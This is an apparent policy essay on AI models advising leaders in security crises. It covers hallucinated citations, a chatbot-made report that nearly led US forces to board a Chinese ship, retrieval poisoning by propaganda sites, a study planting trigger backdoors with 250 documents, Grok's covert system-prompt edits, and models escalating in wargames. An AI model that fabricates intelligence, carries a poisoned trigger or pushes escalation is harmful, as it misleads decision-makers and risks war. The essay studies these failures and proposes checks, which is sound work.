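When a leader asks a chatbot a question in private, only the leader can check the answer, and they asked because they didn't know it. If Trump's reported session with Grok went as described, the CIA's Venezuela analysts could have corrected a mistake only if he or the official who was present had told them about it. Senior advisers also can't rebut an argument they never hear. They may spend an hour answering the reasons the president gives them without knowing that an argument from the chatbot persuaded him.

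Jost's work suggests why a leader might still like consulting a chatbot privately. He argues that leaders accept poor information partly to protect themselves, because the officials who can inform them best can also embarrass them or help to remove them. A chatbot can answer questions about the Iranian navy at midnight, and it seems to avoid this risk because it will not resign in protest or testify to Congress. But integrated institutions produce better information partly because officials check one another's claims and know that others will check theirs, and a private chatbot's answers don't get that scrutiny. A leader who wants it can bring the answer to the next meeting and ask what is wrong with it.

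### Could AI replace lost staff?

The Trump administration has cut the staff who would do this checking. On 22 January 2025, the third day of Trump's second term, the White House told 160 detailees on the National Security Council staff to clear their desks, according to a former official writing for Lawfare. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in May that a further reorganisation would halve a staff of 350, and quoted a White House official who called the council "the ultimate Deep State". Treverton's essay in Defense One (2026) puts the remaining staff at around 150. CNN's June 2026 report gives a lower starting figure of about 200, but all the counts describe a cut of about half or more. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has also shrunk to little more than half its size at the start of the term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut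 about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026).

Former officials told CNN that the cuts damaged planning for the war with Iran. They said a broader council could have coordinated better with the Gulf states, prepared for Iran's response and looked harder at the risk to the Strait of Hormuz. In Ynetnews's retelling, people from the Energy and Treasury departments attended some of the planning sessions, but their agencies' forecasts played little part. Senator Ron Wyden said that an assistant Treasury secretary knew of no one at the Treasury who had analysed energy markets before the attack.

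The White House denies this. Its spokeswoman Anna Kelly told CNN that the council was "more effective and responsive to the President's priorities than ever before". She called it "beyond laughable" to suggest that the relevant agencies had been left out, and said the Pentagon had prepared for anything Iran might do. Most of the critics are unnamed, and former officials may hold grudges. Alexander Gray, the council's chief of staff in Trump's first term, also defended a small council, telling NOTUS that its purpose is to coordinate and that this doesn't take a huge staff.

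AI strengthens Gray's case. One former official told CNN that the departments can do much of the hard work, but that the council is especially good at distilling large amounts of complicated information. Language models are good at that too, so a staff of fewer than a hundred could use them to condense the departments' papers, compare those papers with earlier decisions and cover regions for which it no longer has a specialist.

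The Iran war is a fair test of how much this would help. The Daily Beast's *Secret Oval Office Warning That Trump Ignored Is Leaked*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Gabbard told Trump in February that Iran would close the strait. According to Egypt Independent, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told CNN that he had been "fully briefed" on the risks and judged them worth taking. So the warning probably reached him, and a larger council might not have changed his mind, which counts against the former officials' view. It also counts against the hope that AI would have helped, because almost any current model, asked how Iran might respond to an attack, would have mentioned the strait and so repeated Gabbard's warning.

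More staff could still have improved the preparations. A source told CNN that the American forces in the region were not suited to keeping the strait open. Someone had to notice this before the bombing began and press the Pentagon to fix it, and someone had to ask the Treasury for an oil forecast and follow up when it did not arrive. A model could have written both requests, but it would have had no authority to make the departments answer them.

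A former official described a "fear of bringing bad news to the president", and an AI model has an advantage here because it has no job to lose. But a president can close the chat or rephrase the question, whereas an official who objects can raise the matter again the next morning and find allies in other departments. According to three of CNN's sources, the White House made the cuts at least partly under pressure from the activist Laura Loomer, who claimed that the council was full of disloyal people. If a White House wants fewer objections, it is unlikely to set up its AI to raise them.

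AI can therefore do much of the drafting and summarising that the lost staff did, perhaps faster. It is a poor substitute for people who know which claims to doubt and can hold someone accountable for them. The CSIS plan also depends on such people, because its model would draft questions for policy teams to put to the departments, and a council without those teams would have nobody to ask the questions.

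## How evidence is selected and summarised on its way to the leader

Leaders rarely see the intercepted call or satellite photograph behind a warning. The evidence reaches them through several steps, each of which can introduce errors. An agency collects the material, software retrieves some of it, a model processes it, and a person or program summarises the result. An analyst then puts the summary into a standard report, and a briefer tells the leader about it.

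| Step | What can disappear | What can be invented | What can look too certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Signs outside the agency's instructions | Reports written to please headquarters | One source heard through two agencies |
| Retrieval | Documents the search ranks too low | Planted articles that pass for news | Ten copies of one rumour |
| Reading | A detail deep in a long file | An identification or a citation | A guess about an ambiguous word |
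| Summary | Caveats and dissent | A link between separate events | One moving battery becomes a moving army |
| Formatted report | The model's part in the work | Signs of a check that never took place | A guess in an agency's usual layout |
| Briefing | Whatever doesn't fit into ten minutes | An answer to an unexpected question | Anything said in a confident voice |

A warning that would probably survive one rewriting can still be lost over several. Suppose each of five rewritings has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the words "from a single source" (the figure is made up). If the chances are independent, the warning survives all five only 59 per cent of the time.

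### Collection and retrieval

Intelligence agencies mostly find what they look for. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began RYAN, a joint search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of the instructions. Officers had to watch for lights burning late in government buildings and for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. Gordievsky said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, his colleagues reported ones they did not believe in.

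RYAN also had a computer model, described in a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (declassified in 2015). The model weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic elements, based on what Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. The specialists considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70, while a score below 40 meant dangerous inferiority. By 1984 the score was 45.

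A Soviet leader who saw that figure could not tell which of the 40,000 elements had lowered it, or how much of the fall came from the choice of weights. An error of about 11 per cent could have moved the score from 45 to 40. A source told the Americans that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of the score falling below 40, but nobody has shown that the Politburo would have done so. The historian Simon Miles argues that later writers have exaggerated the whole war scare.

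Analysts in Washington now seem to leave out what their superiors don't want to read, which is the opposite of the problem Gordievsky's colleagues had. In The Straits Times' *Little lily pads* (2026), two former officials and a current one say analysts avoid contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation. Officials also say that the CIA has stopped writing joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council. The CIA replies that it "participates fully" in the council's work. If these officials are right, an AI adviser will not fix the problem, because it can't summarise assessments that analysts never wrote.

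A hostile state can also plant material in the public sources that an AI system retrieves. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways, from a neutral question to an open request for propaganda. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim.

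Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly where reliable outlets had written little on the subject, so they blame gaps in coverage more than successful manipulation. Their figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use. But in the first hours after an explosion at a naval base, there may be almost no reliable coverage, and a government that caused the explosion could have its own articles ready to publish.

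Planted text can also get into a model's training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They did not test whether a similar number could bias a model's judgement about a country, which would be much harder to notice.

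### Reading and summary

A model can also invent the evidence for its own answer. Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and checked all 176 citations. About 20 per cent referred to works that did not exist, and 45 per cent of the citations to real works contained errors. The model invented 6 per cent of the citations on major depression but nearly 30 per cent on two less studied disorders. If the same holds for foreign affairs, a model's citations on an obscure militia will be less reliable than those on the Russian army.

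AI tools still make many errors about sources when they can search the web. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries wrong, often without any sign of doubt. Vendors have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and the new ones probably invent less, but no public test measures how often they invent information when given classified reports.

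Summaries can mislead even when every source is real. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. A summary might say "the drug is effective", for example, when the researchers had reported only that it worked in their patients. The worst models, which included ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of an overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

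Small changes in wording can alter the meaning of an intelligence assessment, as they can in a medical paper. "Two crews reported fuelling one missile" is a reason to look again, but if a summary changes it to "the regime is fuelling its missiles", it might become a reason to strike. A leader who reads only the summary has no reason to ask how many missiles there were.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake. An intelligence report that circulated across the military claimed the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode in September, citing four unnamed sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

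In the fullest retelling, Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts from government databases and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

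All four sources said the military moved towards intercepting the ship, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

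CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that it is unclear what checks anyone made before the report went out and whether the analyst knew about the error. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* gives Iran as the destination, but The Straits Times says CNN did not specify one. Neither newspaper mentions any role for the president. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN.

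TechRadar also exaggerated in its headline, which has "nuclear arms on board". CNN had reported components of a weapons programme.

Officers trust the standard format because it normally means that a trained analyst has weighed the evidence and is ready to defend the conclusion. If a manifest listed vacuum pumps, for example, which either a food factory or a uranium enrichment plant could use, the analyst would be expected to explain why enrichment was more likely. In this case a chatbot had made the identification and got it wrong, and a second use of AI made the error look like ordinary intelligence in the standard format. Readers could not see that it had come from a chatbot. If the analyst had forwarded the chat itself, somebody would probably have asked where the answer came from.

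People can make this mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States claimed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a weeks-long standoff, Saudi inspectors searched it with American advisers present and found none. Judging by that case, a wrongful boarding in 2026 might have ended in diplomatic humiliation rather than war, although forcibly boarding a ship in wartime is much riskier than an agreed inspection.

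AI changes how quickly such errors are made and probably how many there are. One of CNN's sources said this was not the only such fabrication since the tools spread through the intelligence agencies. Some older officials, including supporters of AI, said it had put analysts under pressure to publish faster. Several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust AI. These are impressions, and no agency has published an error rate for reports written with or without AI.

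### The Gulf of Tonkin

The best-documented case of selected evidence reaching a president is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, which involved no AI. On 2 August North Vietnamese boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox*. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. The commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, soon cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. But officials in Washington also had intercepts of North Vietnamese messages that seemed to confirm the attack, and they considered these their best proof. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night. On 7 August Congress passed the resolution that he later used as authority for the war in Vietnam.

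Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, concluded that there was no second attack on US ships in the Gulf of Tonkin on 4 August 1964. The North Vietnamese navy was salvaging boats that night that had been damaged on 2 August. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, an internal study that the agency declassified in 2005, he found that nearly 90 per cent of the intercepts that contradicted the attack were left out of the reports for the Pentagon and the White House. The NSA also merged two messages into one translation. The navy had translated one phrase as the North Vietnamese sacrificing "two comrades", but the NSA translated it as "two ships". The original Vietnamese text has disappeared.

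Hanyok thought NSA staff made an honest mistake and then selected evidence to cover it up, without orders from the White House. The effect on Johnson was the same either way, because the intelligence he received looked like the enemy's own account of the battle.

A language model given all the intercepts from the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, and instructed to look for contradictions, could have identified within minutes that most of them did not fit an attack. But it would have written a clear summary of a battle that never took place if it had received only the reports that the NSA sent up.

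### Labels, originals and second readers

Readers of the ship report needed a record of where each claim came from and who or what had processed it. American agencies already require analysts to cite sources in finished assessments, but citations alone would not have exposed the error, because the manifest and the intercepts were real. The report would also have had to state that a chatbot identified the cargo and that no analyst had confirmed it.

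Such labels must be preserved each time the text is rewritten, and a model that shortens five pages to one may drop them or attach them to the wrong sentence. Software can store them separately, where the model can't edit them. But if a summary merges three claims into one sentence, somebody still has to decide which labels apply to it. Keeping all three and showing the weakest is safest, though it clutters the page. A general notice that AI contributed would soon be useless because it would appear on nearly everything. The label should show whether a model only fixed the layout or decided what cargo was in the hold.

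Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship case, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They want standards that keep all AI-generated errors out of circulated intelligence. No agency has ever kept out all human errors, and a rule that lets readers trace each identification would be easier to enforce. The senators also criticise the withdrawal of Biden's memorandum on AI. The memorandum's rule that readers be warned when analysis is based solely on AI was probably still in force that spring, but an agency could argue that it did not cover a report put together by an analyst.

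A second remedy is to give readers access to the raw items, so that anyone who doubts a sentence can open the source listed for it in the manifest. Secrecy often prevents this, as it did before the Iraq war, when most American analysts could not question the defector codenamed Curveball. Readers also need the expertise to understand the sources. In 1964 senior officials misread translated intercepts as evidence of a later attack, when, as Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, later said, the messages were about the fight on 2 August.

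The most useful check is probably a second reader who has not seen the summary. This person reads the manifest and the intercepts, writes down what the cargo seems to be, and only then compares that answer with the summary. Seeing the summary first would invite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The second reader should also run a separate search, or they will miss whatever the first search missed. Even then, planted articles could mislead both the machine and the reader. The check might take an hour or two. There is time for that before boarding a ship that will be at sea for days, but not after a warning that missiles are already in the air.

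## Who words the question and lists the options

Two officials with the same accurate evidence can steer a leader towards different decisions by wording the question differently. This is called framing, the choice of wording, evidence and options that shapes an answer before any reasoning begins. It affects both people and language models, and advisers used it long before chatbots existed.

### Framing among human advisers

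The standard demonstration is a problem about a disease that threatens to kill 600 Americans. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to choose between two programmes to fight it. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first was chosen by 72 per cent of the students. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the second.

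Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. A large replication project in 2014 found it again, though the effect was about half as big. Some psychologists object that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the first programme a better deal. That would make the students more rational, but the wording could still sway a president. A briefer who says that a raid will bring home 20 of 60 hostages may well get a different order from one who says that 40 will die, even though the forecast is the same.

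Advisers can also frame a decision through the list of options. A familiar habit in Washington is to place the favoured option between two that the leader will probably reject. Peter Rodman, a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush, complained that the military rarely offered much besides "do nothing and thermonuclear war", according to Friend, Karlin and Schulman (2020), in *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*

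A leader may choose an option that advisers included only to make the others look moderate. In December 2019, military officials gave Trump a list of responses to attacks by Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. The most extreme was to kill Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful commander. Firstpost's *Qassem Soleimani death* relays a New York Times report that the officials did not expect Trump to choose it, and that the Pentagon had often offered presidents improbable options to make the others look more palatable. Trump at first rejected the killing, on 28 December, and approved air strikes on a militia instead. A few days later, after watching television reports of an attack on the US embassy in Baghdad, he ordered it. Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

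The option may not have been only padding. Friend and colleagues, who had all worked on such decisions in government, also describe Secretary of State Mike Pompeo as an advocate of the strike, so at least one principal wanted it. But they point out that planners usually give throwaway options much less attention than the one they prefer, so a leader who picks a throwaway gets the least examined plan on the list.

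Barack Obama had the opposite problem in 2009, when the list of options for Afghanistan seemed to push him towards the middle. A blog at Middlebury College gives General Stanley McChrystal's options as 15,000, 40,000 or 80,000 more troops, though other accounts put the lowest at 10,000. According to a New York Times article quoted by PPI, a Washington think tank, a senior official asked why there was no option of 25,000 and then answered himself, "It would have been too tempting". HuffPost reports that Obama spent two months asking for a wider range and told aides that the military was "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted". He eventually sent 30,000. A president who notices he is being steered can resist to some extent, but in a crisis he won't have two months to ask for other options.

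### The layers behind a model's answer

With an AI adviser, more people shape how a question is framed, and some of them work for the vendor. Developers reward some kinds of answers over others during training, which can make a model more or less likely to recommend caution. The vendor's usage rules, the subject of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, determine which requests are allowed. The system prompt adds standing instructions. Whoever operates the system then chooses the model version, the temperature and the documents the model can retrieve. After all this, an official types a question, perhaps with a list of options.

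| Layer | Who controls it | Who can see it | Who can change it during a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The vendor | The vendor; outsiders see only the resulting behaviour | The vendor, usually over days or weeks |
| Usage rules | The vendor, or the vendor and a government by contract | Anyone, for public terms; the two parties, for a private contract | The vendor, or both parties if they renegotiate |
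| System prompt | The vendor of a public chatbot; often the agency on a government platform | Its writers, and users if the writers publish it | Its writers, within minutes |
| Operator's settings | The agency or contractor that runs the platform; the vendor of a public chatbot | Administrators | Administrators, within minutes or hours |
| Question | The leader or a staff member | Anyone who receives the full prompt | Whoever is typing |
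| Option list | The drafters of the option paper | Its readers, who cannot see what the drafters dropped | The drafters, or a leader who demands more options |

A leader who uses a public chatbot controls only the question and the list of options. The system prompt deserves the most suspicion in a crisis, because the vendor can change it in minutes with no visible sign on the leader's screen.

### How much wording and order matter

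Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer even when the prompt's meaning stays the same. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that altering details such as spacing and punctuation shifted one Llama 2 model's accuracy on some tasks by as much as 76 percentage points. Other researchers found that models tended to choose options in certain positions in a multiple-choice list, regardless of what those options were.

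Advice to a president is usually free text, which is harder to score. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait and asked what the American president should do. They collected 20 answers to each prompt and scored the difference between every pair, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms produced a score of 0.08, restructuring the text 0.17, and changing its meaning 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a real difference in content, and all five models gave answers that differed by at least that much.

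One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. The first advised the president to withdraw a damaged destroyer for repairs and send no more troops for now. The second advised him to spend $200 million on speeding up automated defences and to let crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats.

The researchers then tested the effect of wording on four of the models. They wrote two alternatives for every bullet point in the prompt, mixed them into 20 versions with the same meaning, and set the temperature to zero to remove nearly all the randomness. The answers still differed in content, but only about as much as answers to an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and much less than at the default of 1.0. For an official using an ordinary chatbot, chance therefore probably affects the answer more than a choice between synonyms does. The paper's abstract gives the impression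 that rewording has a larger effect than these results show.

Answers varied less when the prompt described a specific incident, in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a narrower question has fewer reasonable answers. An official can therefore get more consistent answers by asking a narrower question, but will hear fewer alternatives.

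Those models are now old, but newer ones are unstable too. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. On questions about escalation (a move to a more violent or dangerous level of conflict), all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. Gemini was the steadiest at 72 per cent and DeepSeek the least steady at 25 per cent.

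Option order explains little of this. Models chose each position in the list of five escalation options about 17 to 23 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected if order had no effect. Order mattered more when models chose whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement. Llama picked whichever option came second 65 per cent of the time.

The same team added sentences warning that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The sentences always appeared together, so the test can't separate the effect of suggesting a strike from the effect of higher stakes, which any sensible adviser would respond to. Changing which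 country asked for advice had a larger effect than adding these sentences.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Experimenters changed the prompts in these tests on purpose and reported the changes. The vendor of Grok, the chatbot Trump reportedly consulted before the Venezuela raid, changed the chatbot's instructions while the public was using it.

In February 2025 Grok was naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, Musk's social network, but it soon stopped. Musk's company xAI admitted that someone had changed the system prompt to shield the two men, and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. On 14 May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification"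 of the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a company statement that someone had circumvented its review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts.

In early July, Grok's published prompt told it to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI risks, linked a rightward shift in Grok's answers to the new instructions, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions in the prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes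 for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as blaming an update to "an upstream code path", meaning software that feeds the chatbot.

The New York Times later measured the effect of such changes by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics" under the May prompt but named the left under the July prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects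 political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

A vendor can change a chatbot's advice quickly and without telling the user, though xAI did so clumsily. When Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation, xAI's owner, Musk, promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, according to WUSF (2025). Nobody has shown that any instruction affected Grok's answers to Trump about Venezuela, and the Times did not test questions about war. But an instruction to distrust the media would apply to reporting from Caracas as well as to reporting on taxes.

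### Neutrality rules for federal purchases

The US government also worries about vendors' politics. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can disclose such judgements by handing over the system prompt or similar documents. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for agencies that December.

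The order's basic demand is sound, because officials should not receive a company's politics as if it were analysis. But its main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration itself opposes. More than 30 civic groups told the budget office in February 2026 that Grok's record was "patently incompatible" with the government's requirements, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services still use Grok to some extent.

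The order has larger gaps for decisions on war. It allows exceptions for national security systems. Like the June 2026 memorandum's clause on model changes, it probably doesn't cover a public chatbot on a president's phone. It is also unclear whether a readiness to recommend force would count as an ideology. The order lets users ask for slanted answers, so a staff member who types a loaded question breaks no rule.

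### One blockade, four questions

In an invented case, a hostile navy has surrounded an ally's main port with twelve warships and turned back two merchant ships without firing a shot. The ally has fuel for 30 days. A staff member attaches the same three-page summary to each of four questions.

| Wording | What it invites | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "How can we break the blockade within a week?" | Escorts, mine clearance, strikes on the fleet | Whether to break it at all, when the fuel will last a month |
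| "How can we avoid a war over the blockade?" | Mediation, neutral inspections, concessions | What the ally suffers if the blockade lasts |
| "What response would restore our credibility?" | A visible show of force | Whether credibility has suffered, and what the ally wants |
| "What might each side want, and what could we do, including nothing?" | A broad survey of motives and responses | A clear priority, unless someone asks for one |

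None of these questions contains a false statement. A capable model might challenge the one-week deadline in the first, but the staff member can't count on it.

The staff member might also add a list of options. One list might offer doing nothing, escorting merchant ships with warships, or sinking the blockading fleet, which makes escorts look like the moderate choice. Another might offer an airlift of fuel, inspections by a neutral country, or escorts. Escorts are then the most dangerous option listed, although the plan, the ships and the risk of a collision are the same. The first list omits the peaceful alternatives. The second does not cover what the leader would do if the hostile navy fired on an escort, which the leader needs to know before sending one.

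### Testing the remedies

The most obvious remedy is to ask more than once. Staff could try four wordings with each of the two lists and repeat each combination five times, which would give 40 answers in minutes. The repeats are necessary because answers to identical prompts varied so much in the Taiwan Strait experiment. With one answer per wording, staff could easily mistake chance for an effect of the wording. If nearly all 40 answers advise against escorts, the wording probably isn't responsible, though the advice could still be wrong. If the answers split, staff can look for the assumption that explains the difference.

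Somebody could also read 40 answers and show the leader the most convenient one. Staff can guard against this by agreeing on the wordings beforehand and reporting the full count. They also need to look for assumptions that all the wordings share. All four questions above presuppose a blockade, which international law treats as an act of war. If the hostile state calls its action a customs inspection, at least one question should start from that claim.

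Asking an open question before showing the model any list should reduce the list's influence on its answer. Jensen and colleagues tested something close to this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which diplomats do all the time but the fixed list had left out. But two experts reviewed all 40 alternatives proposed across all subjects, and for 28 of them at least one expert matched the proposal to the listed option the model had usually chosen before. An open question will therefore probably produce more conditions and combinations than new ideas. It is still worth asking because it takes little effort, provided it is asked in a fresh conversation where the model has not seen the list.

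Training officials to ask better questions would also help, depending on what they learn. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends "precise, logically structured questions". But an official who asks "How can we break the blockade within a week?" has asked a precise question while already assuming that the government should break the blockade, and do it within a week. Officials would also need to learn to spot such assumptions.

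Published system prompts let outsiders such as Hansen connect Grok's new answers to new instructions, but they don't show everything that shapes an answer. Later in July 2025, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. The published prompt contained no such instruction, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and searched for its maker's. The company then added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis.

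A government could detect more changes by copying the Times's method. It would keep a fixed set of crisis questions, run them every day on each model its officials use, and warn those officials when the answers change. This would detect a change in any layer the vendor controls, including training, without the vendor's cooperation. It would not show which answers were right, and it would miss a small change on a subject outside the set.

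All these checks require a record of the exact question. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI prompts and results when they rely on them for a decision, but according to FedScoop, agencies judge for themselves when that applies. Officials who use a model for an option paper could attach the full prompt as an annex, so that a minister who distrusts the answer can see the question.

Officials who disagree could also draft the questions together. A diplomat might ask how long the ally can hold out and what the hostile government would accept, while an admiral might ask what happens if a mine sinks the first escort. No published experiment seems to have compared this with ordinary drafting, so the argument for it relies on the example of human advisers, who notice a rival's loaded question more quickly than their own. Joint drafting would take longer than having one aide type a prompt,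 and two departments can overlook the same thing. If they can't agree on the wording, the staff should put both versions to the AI and give the leader both answers, each printed below its question.

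## What language models recommend in simulated crises

A leader who consults the same model about many crises needs to know whether it tends to favour force or restraint. Researchers have tested this in simulated crises, but their results seem to conflict. In one study, GPT-5.2 crossed the study's threshold for nuclear use in nine of its 14 games, while in another it recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. The model had very different tasks in the two studies, which probably explains much of the gap.

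### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports an early experiment in which language models played a wargame, a structured simulation of a conflict. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the setup in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries, each with its own history and goals. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, and a language model then described the new situation. Rivera and colleagues scored each action from -2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. They tested five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2) and ran each simulation ten times.

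In Rivera and colleagues' war game, all five models escalated early and none de-escalated over the two simulated weeks, even when the game began without a crisis. Their sudden escalations followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one of the five not trained on human ratings of its answers, so an official using an ordinary chatbot would be unlikely to encounter a model like it. The game had no human players, so its results can't be used to judge whether diplomats would have done better.

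In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played National Security Council officials advising the president on a standoff near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia boats. In the first of two moves, the teams recommended when American crews could fire and how they could use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. Each model wrote a discussion among a team of invented experts and then chose the team's actions.

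GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Some of the differences were towards restraint. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

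The president instructed the teams to protect American lives first, then to limit damage to the carrier group, and then to avoid escalating the crisis. When the researchers added these instructions to the briefing, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at the Chinese boats more often. It may have given most weight to the first instruction, but a president who had just asked for restraint would not expect more firing. The two newer models did not choose to fire more often, although they chose some of the hold-fire options less often.

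Lamparth and colleagues also tried describing every member of a simulated team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". Neither description significantly changed what any of the models chose. An official who asked one of these models to respond as a particular minister or foreign leader would probably have received the model's usual answer, attributed to that person.

### Nuclear games between newer models

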